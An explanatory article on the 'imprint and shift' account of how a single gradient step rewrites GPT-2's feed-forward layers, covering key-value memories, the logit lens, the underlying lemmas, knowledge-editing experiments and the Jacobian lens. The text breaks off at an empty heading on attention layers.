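# Shahar Katz on the "imprint and shift" mechanism of knowledge storage in MLP layers

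## Feed-forward layers, gradients and the logit lens

The "imprint and shift" mechanism is an account of how a single training step changes a language model's feed-forward layers, where many researchers think such models store most of their factual knowledge. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Backward Lens* and illustrated it with one edit. A medium-sized version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona", and the edit trains it for one step to answer "Paris". By their account, the step adds copies of a layer's inputs to its first weight matrix, or subtracts them (the imprint), and moves the second matrix toward the vector for "Paris" (the shift).

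Shahar Katz works on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. The "imprint and shift" claim is joint work by Katz and Yonatan Belinkov, then both at the Technion in Israel, and Mor Geva and Lior Wolf, then both at Tel Aviv University. Their paper won a Best Paper Award in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. A year earlier, *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) had introduced a tool that draws GPT-2's processing of a prompt as a graph and labels the nodes with words. Wolf has co-written every paper after the 2024 one on Katz's ACL Anthology page, including a 2025 study of gradients in attention layers.

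### From tokens to the MLP layer

A language model takes tokens as input and produces tokens as output. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model first replaces each token of the prompt with its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. At the end, a decoding matrix, which holds one vector per token, turns the final state back into tokens. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its vector and the final state, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is high when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

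GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to decode outputs, so "Paris" has one vector for both. Some other models use separate matrices, and in those the embedding relevant to the shift is the one in the decoding matrix.

Between input and output, the smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks and the largest has 48. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every block reads this vector and adds to it, first through an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then through an MLP layer (the usual name for a feed-forward layer), which processes each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, an MLP layer in the middle of the model can add information that the decoding matrix uses many blocks later.

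Leaving out bias terms and normalisation, the MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = f(x·FF1)·FF2

Here x is the vector that enters the layer. The first matrix, FF1, turns it into a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function f acts on each number in that vector separately. GPT-2's version leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The second matrix, FF2, returns the vector to its original length, and the result is added to the residual stream.

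Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 of them in every MLP layer. A neuron has one vector of incoming weights in FF1, which can be written k, and one vector of outgoing weights in FF2, written v, and both are as long as an embedding. Sorting the formula by neuron gives the same computation in another form:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

How closely the input matches a neuron's k determines how much of the neuron's v the layer adds to the output. Newer models, such as the Llama family, also have a third matrix that gates each neuron, so each neuron has two incoming vectors instead of one.

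### Neurons as keys and values

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, but for some years researchers studied them far less than attention. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted the sum above as a memory lookup. The incoming vectors are keys, which the layer matches against the input, and the outgoing vectors are values, which it returns in proportion to the match. Others had already noticed that the formula resembles an earlier design called a neural memory. The paper's new contribution was to examine what a trained model had stored in these keys and values.

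They used an existing 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each key, they tested every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes that activated the key most. Graduate students in language processing then searched each set for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow. One key in the first layer, for example, responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, the patterns were more often about meaning, and a key in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

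This is decent evidence that keys respond to something recognisable, though only one annotator judged each key. The argument against coincidence was that random sentences would rarely share a pattern. Comparing real keys with random vectors would be a stricter test, because the examples that activate a random vector most strongly might also resemble one another.

The evidence on values was thinner. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output embeddings, which gives every token a score, and checked whether the top token was the next word in the text that most strongly activated the matching key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. Agreement rose from layer 11 onward, peaking at 3.5%. Chance agreement would be 0.0004%, so the link is real, but the top token and the next word differed for the great majority of neurons. Agreement was much higher in the clearest cases. One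 value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that most activated its key, such as "owing in large".

A layer's output usually depends on many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value vector in it. If a fact is stored in an MLP layer, it is therefore probably spread across many neurons, and a training step that changes the fact would have to update many of them.

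In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) interpreted the values more exactly. If a neuron with activation m and value v adds m·v to the residual stream, and the model decodes the result directly, each token's score changes by m times the dot product of v with that token's embedding. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so raising a token's score by 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token whose score is unchanged. The dot product is fixed in the weights, while m depends on the input. Adding the embedding of "Paris" to a neuron's value therefore makes the neuron promote "Paris" more strongly whenever its activation is positive, which is the kind of change that the shift describes.

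To test what values promote, Geva and colleagues again used annotators, who this time looked at the 30 top tokens of ten values per layer and of random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the smallest GPT-2, annotators could assign 37% of the values' top tokens to some concept, against 16% for the random vectors. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55% and 23%. One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" among its top tokens. Most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no concept, although Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some because they saw the tokens without context. Turning up just ten chosen values in GPT-2 cut the toxicity of its text by almost half, which is stronger evidence that values affect what the model writes, roughly in the way their top tokens suggest.

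The rival approach to interpreting a layer is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a model's internal vectors into simpler features. It appeals to researchers who worry that single neurons mix too many concepts to interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) scored both approaches on a standard set of tests in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* and found similar results, in newer models as well as GPT-2. Some of those tests do a poor job of telling methods apart. On one that measures how well features predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, the neurons of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.83, the autoencoder 0.85 and a network with random weights 0.80.

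Work from 2026 mostly supports interpreting individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. However, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) hold that most neurons mix several concepts, though they showed that a neuron's weights can be split into parts that each promote a readable group of tokens.

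### Loss, backward pass and gradient step

Changing a trained model requires a measure of how wrong its current answer is, called the loss. For the Messi edit, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target token, "Paris". The loss is about 4.6 at a probability of 1%, about 0.7 at 50%, and zero at 100%.

The forward pass runs the prompt through the model from the first layer to the last. The backward pass starts from the loss and goes through the layers in reverse, computing how the loss would respond to a small change in each layer's output. For one layer and one token position, the result is the error vector δ, which Katz and colleagues call the Vector-Jacobian Product (VJP). It has one entry for each number in the layer's output, which is positive if raising that number would raise the loss and negative if raising it would lower the loss. To reduce the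 loss, the output should therefore move against the error vector. This sign is easy to lose track of, and it matters when reading these vectors as words.

The loss in this example depends only on the prediction after the last token, "for". Earlier positions, such as those of "Messi", still receive error vectors because attention carried information from them to the last position, and the backward pass follows the same connections in reverse.

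The gradient of a weight matrix gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It depends only on the input vectors that entered the layer on the forward pass and the error vectors that reached its output on the backward pass. A gradient step multiplies the gradient by a small positive number, the step size η, and subtracts the result from the weights. Ordinary training repeats this many times over batches of text, usually with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales each weight's change. Katz and colleagues studied the simplest version, a single step on one prompt without rescaling.

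### The logit lens

The technique they applied to these vectors came from a blog post, *interpreting GPT*, in which nostalgebraist (2020) pointed out that GPT-2's vectors keep the same number of dimensions from the first block to the last, so they can be decoded early. To do this, one applies the model's final normalisation and decoding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as though that layer were the last, and sees which tokens score highest. The scores before softmax are called logits, hence the name "logit lens".

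Katz and Belinkov, for example, ran GPT-2 on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" and applied the logit lens to the residual stream before and after one attention layer. The probability of "Tokyo" rose from less than 1% to 25%. They traced the increase to the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel. Of the two heads with the largest outputs, one decoded to "Yamato" and other Japanese terms and the other to "cities", and adding the two outputs produced "Tokyo".

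The logit lens is not guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its vectors into new coordinates at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. The final output would be the same, but the lens would return gibberish for the layers in between. nostalgebraist suggested that the residual stream prevents this. Each layer adds to what is already there, so there is little reason for the coordinates to change midway. In practice the coordinates do not match perfectly, and readings from the earliest layers are often nonsense. The post also warned that the vectors probably hold information that a ranking of tokens cannot show.

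By early 2024 researchers had applied the logit lens to most of what a forward pass uses or produces, including the residual stream between blocks, the keys and values of MLP layers, and the weight matrices of attention layers. Katz and Belinkov had also applied it to the vectors that attention retrieves from earlier tokens. As far as Katz and colleagues knew, nobody had yet tried to read a gradient as tokens. Studies of learning mostly treated gradients as whole matrices. In GPT-2 medium, the gradient of a single MLP matrix has about 4.2 million entries, and decoding it neuron by neuron would produce 4,096 rankings of the vocabulary.

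## What the mathematics of one gradient step shows

A few vectors determine all 4.2 million entries of that gradient. Take a layer that computes z = x·W for one token. If the weight in row a and column b rises slightly, the b-th output rises by x_a times as much, and the loss responds to that output at the rate δ_b. So the loss changes with that weight at the rate x_a·δ_b. The matrix of all such products is the outer product of x and δ, written xᵀδ. A prompt of n tokens sends n inputs through the same matrix, and their contributions add up:

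gradient of W = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + xₙᵀδₙ

GPT-2 splits "Lionel Messi plays for" into six tokens: "L", "ion", "el", "Messi", "plays" and "for". Six pairs of vectors, one for each token, therefore determine the gradient of an MLP matrix. In GPT-2 medium, each pair has one vector of 1,024 numbers and one of 4,096, so the six pairs contain about 31,000 numbers.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. Every row of the outer product xᵀδ is a multiple of δ, so its rank is 1, or 0 if either vector is zero. A sum of n outer products therefore has rank at most n. Earlier researchers had noticed that the gradient for a single input has low rank. In Lemma 4.1, Katz and colleagues extended this to a sequence of tokens and predicted that the rank should equal n unless some inputs or error vectors are linear combinations of the others.

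The last MLP layer is an exception. No attention layer follows it to connect the final prediction with the other five positions, so the error vectors at those positions are zero and the gradient has rank 1.

The logit lens can only read vectors as long as a token embedding. In FF1 that is the input x, because FF1's error vector has one entry per neuron. In FF2 the lengths are the other way round. Its input is the list of neuron activations, which can be written m, and its error vector has the length of an embedding. Sorted by neuron, the two gradients are

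gradient of neuron j's key = ε₁[j]·x₁ + … + εₙ[j]·xₙ

gradient of neuron j's value = m₁[j]·δ₁ + … + mₙ[j]·δₙ

where ε is the error vector at FF1's output and δ, from here on, the one at FF2's. All 4,096 keys change by mixtures of the same six inputs, and all 4,096 values by mixtures of the same six error vectors. Decoding six vectors per matrix is enough.

### What the first error vector contains

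For FF2 there is a better reason to decode the error vectors, which is that the backward pass builds them out of token embeddings. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the target and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. Going back through the decoding matrix multiplies each of these numbers by the token's embedding e and adds up the results:

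δ = (p(target) − 1)·e(target) + the sum of p(k)·e(k) over all other tokens k

Suppose the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.7, "Madrid" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.1, and the target is "Paris". By Lemma 5.1, δ is then 0.7 times the embedding of "Barcelona", plus 0.2 times that of "Madrid", minus 0.9 times that of "Paris". The gradient step subtracts δ, so it adds the embedding of "Paris" and subtracts the other two.

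The target's embedding has the largest weight in this vector by absolute value, and Katz and colleagues describe it as dominant. But the weights sum to zero, so the step removes exactly as much weight from the other tokens as it adds to the target. If the model is unsure, the step spreads the removal thinly over many tokens. If the model gives "Barcelona" 98% and "Paris", the target, 1%, their weights are 0.98 and −0.99 respectively. The step subtracts the vector, so it removes the old answer almost as strongly as it adds the new one. Editing usually targets facts the model is confident about, and for these "from Barcelona to Paris" describes the shift better than "toward Paris".

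The lemma is exact only for the last token at the top of the model, and only without the final normalisation. The residual stream carries the same vector back to lower layers, but the layers above them add their own terms. At earlier positions, attention also transforms the error. Measurements are needed to tell whether the target is still prominent there.

The output layer also loses most of the list of p and p − 1 weights (the logit gradient) on the way back, because the list has one number per token in the vocabulary and is far longer than the error vector. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured this loss in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, using 10,000 web documents. Between 95 and 99% of the gradient's norm (its length) lay in directions that the output layer does not pass back. The loss is less severe than it sounds, because the lost and surviving parts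 are perpendicular. Their squared lengths add up to the square of the original length, so the surviving part is still roughly 14 to 31% as long as the original. That fits the cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 that they report between the two.

Lemma 5.1 still holds, because it describes the vector that comes out after the compression. The target's coefficient keeps its negative sign. The next five to ten coefficients shrink but stay correlated with the originals, and those of unlikely tokens become noisier. The finding does change how far one can reason from the weights to the vector, because many different lists of weights give the same δ, and tokens with similar embeddings share the signal. In GPT-2, with the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907.", the correct token always had the strongest coefficient after compression, but spelling variants of "Wayne" came close to it, and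 training on "May" also reinforced "Might". A step toward "Paris" is probably also a step toward tokens with similar embeddings.

Godey and Artzi also argue that the compression slows training. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes this using evidence from very small models, and points out that the part lost in compression still trains the decoding matrix. That part has no effect in an edit that doesn't change the decoding matrix.

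### What the step does to each matrix

Lemma 5.2 describes what happens if the same inputs go through the layer again after the step. FF2 is the simpler case. For one token, the gradient of neuron j's value is m_j·δ, so the step changes v_j to v_j − η·m_j·δ. On the second run the neuron multiplies its value by m_j again, and its contribution changes by −η·m_j²·δ. Over all neurons,

change in the layer's output = −η·(m₁² + m₂² + …)·δ

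Squares are never negative, so the output always moves against the error vector.

If two neurons have activations of 2 and −0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the first neuron's value changes by −0.2δ and its contribution by −0.4δ. The second neuron's value changes by +0.05δ, but its activation is negative, so its contribution changes by −0.025δ. The total change is −0.425δ. GPT-2's activations never fall below about −0.17, though those of Llama models can. The lemma's wording, that the step subtracts error vectors from FF2's neurons, is a little loose, because the step adds the error vector to neurons with negative activations. The contributions of those neurons still change by a negative multiple of δ.

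In the Messi example, −0.425δ is about 0.38 times "Paris", minus 0.30 times "Barcelona", minus 0.09 times "Madrid". If this were the last layer, and the three embeddings were perpendicular and had length one, "Paris" would rise from 10% to 17%, and "Barcelona" would fall from 70% to 61% but remain the most likely answer. "Madrid" would rise slightly, to 22%, because the step subtracts less of it than of "Barcelona".

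For FF1, the gradient of neuron j's key is ε_j·x, so the key becomes k_j − η·ε_j·x. When the same x comes in again, the neuron's pre-activation (its dot product with the input, before the function f) changes by

−η·ε_j·|x|²

where |x|² is the sum of the squared entries of x. Take x = (1, 2), an error of −0.3 and a step size of 0.1. The key gains (0.03, 0.06), a small copy of the input, and the pre-activation rises by 0.1 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.15. A positive error would have removed a copy and lowered it.

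The lemma leaves open which neurons gain a copy and which lose one. The chain rule settles it. Neuron j affects the loss only by adding f(x·k_j)·v_j to the output, so

ε_j = f′(x·k_j)·(δ·v_j)

where f′ is the slope of f. Suppose the slope is positive, as it is for any neuron with a positive pre-activation. If the neuron's value already points toward the target and away from the old answer, δ·v_j is negative, and the imprint strengthens the neuron's response to this prompt. If the value points the other way, the imprint weakens it. A neuron that promotes "Paris" comes to respond more to "Lionel Messi plays for", and one that promotes "Barcelona" responds less.

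In the key-value view of MLP layers, the imprint edits the keys, which changes how much the layer uses each of its existing values for this prompt, and the shift edits the values themselves. Katz and colleagues describe these as two phases, although one backward pass computes both and the gradient step applies them together.

### Effects on other prompts

An edit to the weights stays in place for every later prompt. Suppose another prompt produces activations m′ in the edited layer. Its neurons multiply the changed values by m′ instead of m, and the same algebra gives

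change in the layer's output = −η·(m′·m)·δ

Only the overlap m′·m, the dot product of the two lists of activations, depends on the new prompt. With m = (2, −0.5) as before, a prompt with activations (1, 1) has an overlap of 1.5, so its output changes by −0.15δ, about a third of the effect on the edited prompt. Activations of (0.25, 1) give an overlap of zero, so the output doesn't change. If the overlap is negative, the edit pushes the output away from "Paris".

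Under the formula, an edit's effect on another prompt depends on which neurons that prompt activates, not on what it means. A prompt about another footballer will receive part of the edit if it activates the same neurons, even if the new fact shouldn't apply to it, and a paraphrase will miss the edit if it activates different ones. The formula therefore predicts the harm to similar prompts that editing tests measure. It also applies within the edited prompt, where each token's output changes by a sum over all n error vectors, weighted by overlap. The published proof of Lemma 5.2, however, handles one token at a time.

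The formula is a special case of a result from the 1960s, which Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) restated for modern networks in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. A linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as its initial weights plus a memory of every training step. The memory stores each training input with its error vector, scaled by −η. Given a new input, it returns the sum of the stored errors, each weighted by the overlap between its training input and the new one. An input perpendicular to all the stored ones gets the output of the initial weights. The keys in this memory are training inputs, whereas the keys that Geva and colleagues studied are weights, so the two memories are different descriptions of a layer.

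Irie and colleagues also showed that such overlap can cause errors. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case the network classified a "1" as a "3". The image overlapped strongly with stored examples of dresses, which were class 3 in the clothing data.

The same change to one layer's output can affect the final answer differently for each prompt, because later layers process it differently. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives the general formula for how a small step on one prompt changes the predictions for another. The change depends on three factors: the other prompt's current probabilities, a measure of similarity between the two prompts' gradients over all the weights, and the list of p and p − 1 values from Lemma 5.1. FF2's share of the similarity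 contains the overlap m′·m.

The outer products and the overlap formula predate the work of Katz and colleagues. Their newer claim is that the stored errors are made of token embeddings and can be read as words.

### How much depends on the simplifications

Lemma 5.2 treats the two matrices separately, but a real step changes both. Changing FF1 slightly changes the activations on the second run, and the shift is multiplied by these new activations. The discrepancy is proportional to η², so it is negligible for small steps but may matter for an edit that changes an answer in a single step. The lemma also assumes that the layer's inputs stay fixed, which is false if the step updates earlier layers too.

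Another worry concerns the function f. Katz and colleagues note that GPT-2's version rises only above about −0.75, so below that point a higher pre-activation means a lower activation. This turns out to matter less than it seems. The slope f′ appears once in ε_j and again when the change in pre-activation becomes a change in activation, so for a small step the activation changes by

−η·|x|²·f′(x·k_j)²·(δ·v_j)

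The square removes the sign of the slope, so neurons that promote the target still contribute more, even if the step subtracts a copy of the input.

The derivation also leaves out layer normalisation, dropout and bias terms. The final normalisation sits between the last MLP layer and the decoding matrix. On the backward pass it rescales the entries of the error vector and removes two of its directions, so the MLP layer receives a distorted sum of embeddings. Dropout sets random entries to zero during training, which blocks the error at those entries, but one can switch it off for an edit. Bias terms may be harder to deal with, because the gradient of FF2's bias is δ itself. A step that also trains the bias therefore adds −ηδ to the layer's output for every prompt, whatever the overlap.

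Llama's MLP layers use a gated design called SwiGLU, which is now the most widely used of its kind, according to *Prox* (2026). If g and u are a neuron's two incoming vectors, called the gate and "up" vectors, its activation is s(x·g)·(x·u), where s is a smooth function similar to GPT-2's. The output matrix works as before, as *MuEdit* (2026) also notes, so the argument for the shift still applies. The imprint is split between g and u, which both change by multiples of the input, but the sign of each change depends on the other vector. For instance, to strengthen a neuron when x·g is slightly negative, the step must subtract a multiple of the input from u.

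Gating also makes it hard to say whether the imprint or the shift contributes more to the change in output, because the balance depends partly on how the model's weights happen to be scaled. Doubling every "up" vector in a Llama layer and halving every value doesn't change what the model computes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that the gradients then scale in opposite directions. With the same step size, the shift's effect on the output would be four times as large, and the effect of changing the "up" vectors would be a quarter as large.

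Adam departs further from the theory. Its first step moves every weight by about the same amount, using only the sign of the gradient. For a single token, the output still moves in a direction that lowers the loss, but that direction is given by the signs of δ's entries and is no longer a sum of token embeddings. With several tokens, the update can also have a rank well above n. Lemma 5.1 still holds because the error vectors don't change, but the simple form of Lemma 5.2 no longer does.

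The weights in Lemma 5.1 change over many steps. Once "Paris" reaches 90%, its weight is only −0.1. In full training the embeddings change too, so successive steps push toward different vectors for the same token. The closest work on that setting is *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which derives the form of a model's parameters early in training from scratch. A model whose parameters start near zero gives every token about the same probability. The p and p − 1 weights then depend only on which token comes next in the text, so summing the outer products over a corpus counts how often each token follows another, relative to an even spread. The output matrix starts out as a multiple of this table of counts.

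Im and colleagues checked their formulas on a three-layer model trained on simple stories. After 30 passes through the data, all the learned weights still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the predicted ones. But the theory covers only attention-only models, and it represents each token by its own fixed vector instead of a learned embedding. For MLP layers, they offer only a hypothesis, based on measurements in Pythia-1.4B, that these layers work much like attention's value matrices early in training.

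## What appears when real gradients are read as words

To check the theory on trained models, Katz and colleagues measured real gradients in several sizes of GPT-2 and in Meta's Llama2-7B. They sampled 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs factual prompts with false target answers. They ran one backward pass per prompt, with plain gradient descent and no batching.

The ranks were almost exactly as predicted. In every layer but the last, the gradient's rank equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time, and in the last layer it was 1. Once in a few dozen examples, the rank fell one or two short. Repeated words don't explain this, because GPT-2's position information gives each copy a different input. The algebra already rules out a rank above the prompt length. The measurements add that a prompt's inputs and error vectors are rarely redundant, though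 many of the error vectors are tiny.

### The Messi edit, position by position

Katz and colleagues worked through the Messi edit in layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. For each position, the table lists the length of the error vector at FF2, the tokens the logit lens ranks lowest for that vector, and the tokens the lens ranks highest for the input to FF1.

| Position | Length of error vector | Lowest-ranked tokens, FF2 error | Highest-ranked tokens, FF1 input |
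|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.029 | Paris, Paris, ienne | punctuation, the |
| ion | 0.035 | France, ée, É | fall, fish, wood |
| el | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France | Cruz, McC, Esp |
| Messi | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain | Jr, Junior, Sr |
| plays | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit | football, golf, alongside |
| for | 0.165 | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen | Team, team, a |

The bottom of the ranking matters for FF2 because the update step subtracts the error vector. "Paris" appears twice because GPT-2 has one token for the word with a leading space and another without. "Copenhagen" probably comes third because its embedding is similar to that of "Paris".

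The row for "Messi" fits the theory poorly. Its error vector is as long as the one at "for", but its lowest tokens are fragments with no visible link to Paris. The ranking at "for" doesn't fit perfectly either. Its top tokens include "ceremonial" and "ado" but not "Barcelona", so in this layer we can see the new answer being added but not the old one being removed.

Decoding the 4,096 neurons of FF2 separately gives a similar result. The largest changes are almost identical to the error vector at "for" with its sign flipped, so they have "Paris" at the top. Some medium-sized changes have "Paris" at the bottom because they belong to neurons with negative activations.

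For FF1, the step adds or subtracts copies of the inputs in the last column. At "for", the input reads as "Team", which is roughly what the model predicts next at that depth. One of the most heavily changed FF1 neurons reads as "Football", "Jr" and "Team", apparently a blend of the inputs at "plays", "Messi" and "for". These readings are a weaker test than the ones for FF2, because researchers had already decoded such inputs on the forward pass and the algebra guarantees that the gradient consists of them. The readings show what the copies contain, but they could not have disproved the copying.

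### Subtracting the old answer

The old answer is easier to see in Llama2. One edit changes the answer to "Eddy Cue is employed by" from "Apple" to "BBC". At the last position, "by", "Apple" ranks highest in several middle layers, so the step subtracts it. "BBC" is the third least probable token there, and an empty token is the least probable. At two earlier positions, "ue" and "is", "BBC" is the least probable token in several layers.

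In Llama2, the ranking for the token "for" in the Messi edit also has "Barcelona" at the top, with "Argentina" near the top in the highest layers. "Argentina" was the model's second choice, and the formula for the first error vector predicts that likely alternatives will appear this way. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the ranking for an edit that makes Pikachu a type of "music" has "Pokémon" at one end and "music" at the other.

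These are chosen examples. Over the 100 edits, the original answer ranks fairly high in the later layers, but not as close to the top as the target is to the bottom. The sample may partly explain this. Before any edit, the models answered about 84% of the prompts wrongly, mostly with words like "a", "is" and "the", so in most cases the step demoted a function word rather than a fact. The sample is therefore limited evidence about replacing one confidently predicted fact with another, the case where the formula predicts the strongest subtraction.

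Katz and colleagues found that only the FF1 readings differed between right and wrong answers. When a model answered correctly, its answer rose gradually in the ranking over the first half of the layers. Function words held a steady rank from early on.

### Where the updates concentrate

In GPT2-xl, the long error vectors are mainly at the subject's tokens (such as the name of a person or product) in the early layers and at the prompt's last token in later layers. The main text places this second group in the second quarter of the layers, while an appendix places it around the middle. Most other error vectors are close to zero.

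When Katz and colleagues edited a model to complete "Ipod Nano, developed by" with "BMW" instead of "Apple", the largest error vectors were at "Pod". They suggest that such updates change what attention later retrieves from the subject. The editing method ROME also makes its change at the last token of the subject.

The length of an error vector is an imperfect measure of how much the weights change, because each position's contribution to the gradient also scales with the length of its input. Katz and colleagues found no correlation between the length of the input and the length of the error vector. Their map is a better guide to where the loss is sensitive to a layer's output.

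When the error vectors at the last position are read as tokens, the target ranks among the least probable through most layers of GPT-2 medium, GPT2-xl and Llama2. This is unsurprising, because the residual stream carries the first error vector down to every layer at that position. Earlier positions receive error vectors only through attention, so a low rank for the target there is better evidence that the vectors remain readable as tokens. In GPT2-xl, the target usually ranks near the bottom at these earlier positions, though less reliably in the first and last layers.

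### When the readings fail

Very short vectors produce meaningless readings. In the Messi edit, the neurons with the smallest changes all rank a comma, "the" and "and" highest and fragments such as "VIDIA" lowest. A vector of zeros gives the same result.

The logit lens causes this. Its normalisation step divides a vector by its standard deviation, but first adds a small constant (0.00001 in GPT-2) to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. In GPT-2 medium, a vector of length 0.165 therefore reaches about 85% of the usual size after normalisation, one of length 0.03 reaches 28%, and one of length 0.001 only 1%. The step then adds a fixed bias vector, which determines most of the ranking when the normalised vector is very small.

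Katz and colleagues also tried a "normalised logit lens", which rescales each vector before applying the lens. More positions in the Messi edit then read as "Paris", and "music" appeared in many more places in the Pikachu edit. Rescaling recovers the direction of a short vector, but the update is still tiny, so a table of normalised readings can easily make an edit look more widespread than it is.

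Gradients in early layers are harder to read as words. In the lowest layers of the Pikachu edit, the gradient at the last position decodes to strings like "DISTR" and "tick", and rescaling doesn't help. Katz and colleagues left open whether gradients in all layers use the same coordinates as token embeddings, or whether those in early layers need another transformation first.

Critics of the logit lens also object that its readings correlate with a model's behaviour without explaining what causes it. Katz and colleagues reply that, at least in later layers, the gradient step does put token embeddings into the weights. That is a fair answer about what the step writes, but only an intervention can show whether writing "Paris" there is enough to change the model's answer.

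### The Jacobian lens and the early layers

A newer method may supply the missing transformation. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian, J, is a matrix that describes how a small change in the residual stream at one layer changes the model's final state. They averaged J for each layer over many positions in 1,000 prompts, then applied that average to a vector before decoding it. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged.

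The lens gives every token a vector at every layer. Murphy and Brostow (2026) state the definition compactly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. If e is a token's vector in the decoding matrix, adjusted for the final normalisation, its lens vector is

v = Jᵀe

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. On average, v is the direction that most increases the token's score.

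Gurnee and colleagues found causal evidence that these vectors affect a model's answers. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the lens vector for the chosen item with the vector for another item. The new item was among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

The error vectors in an edit have almost the same form. The backward pass starts with the weighted sum of token embeddings in Lemma 5.1, whose weights can be written c. To reach a lower layer, it multiplies this sum by Jᵀ, where J now links that layer and position to the final prediction of this one prompt. So

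δ = c₁·Jᵀe₁ + c₂·Jᵀe₂ + c₃·Jᵀe₃ + …

with one term per token in the vocabulary. Each Jᵀe is a prompt-specific version of a lens vector. This is an inference from the two sets of definitions, but it needs nothing beyond the chain rule. It means that early layers do need another transformation in principle, and that the transformation is Jᵀ. What remains uncertain is whether an average over many prompts comes close enough to the J of a particular edit.

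A correction designed for the forward pass may not work for gradients. Murphy and Brostow point out that if a matrix M changes a layer's coordinates without changing what the model computes, activations are multiplied by M but lens vectors by the inverse transpose of M. Error vectors are also multiplied by the inverse transpose. The corrections for activations and gradients agree only if M is a rotation, up to an overall scale.

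An error vector can also be read in two ways. One reading identifies the lens vectors it consists of. The other predicts what will happen once the step has written it into FF2 and the layer adds it to the residual stream. The dot product with each lens vector gives the second reading, since it estimates the effect on each token's score. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) used both readings in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, though for a direction associated with a model's assistant persona, not for a gradient.

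The practical gain for gradients may be modest. Gurnee and colleagues report that readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model, where help is most needed. They also average over effects on all later positions, whereas the loss in an edit depends on only one. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated their core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). But he notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly on the Gurnee team's tests, although the team considers them better in earlier layers.

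The Jacobian lens has done poorly on GPT-2, the main model in the gradient experiments. An independent test compared how well the two lenses recovered the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where it did better in the remaining layer by a single rank. It also did worse at predicting later tokens. The test used at most 150 text sequences, far fewer than Anthropic's 1,000 prompts, but increasing the number from 30 to 150 made almost no difference.

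A separate analysis of GPT-2 medium partly answers this question. It found that a few directions in the averaged matrix were about ten times as strong as the path through the residual stream, and that they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J improved the readings in every layer, and in layer 12 the corrected lens scored slightly higher than the logit lens on one measure (0.294 against 0.275). There is not yet a good reason to prefer the averaged lens for GPT-2 gradients, even though the exact Jᵀ for each prompt is the right transformation.

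### The attention layers

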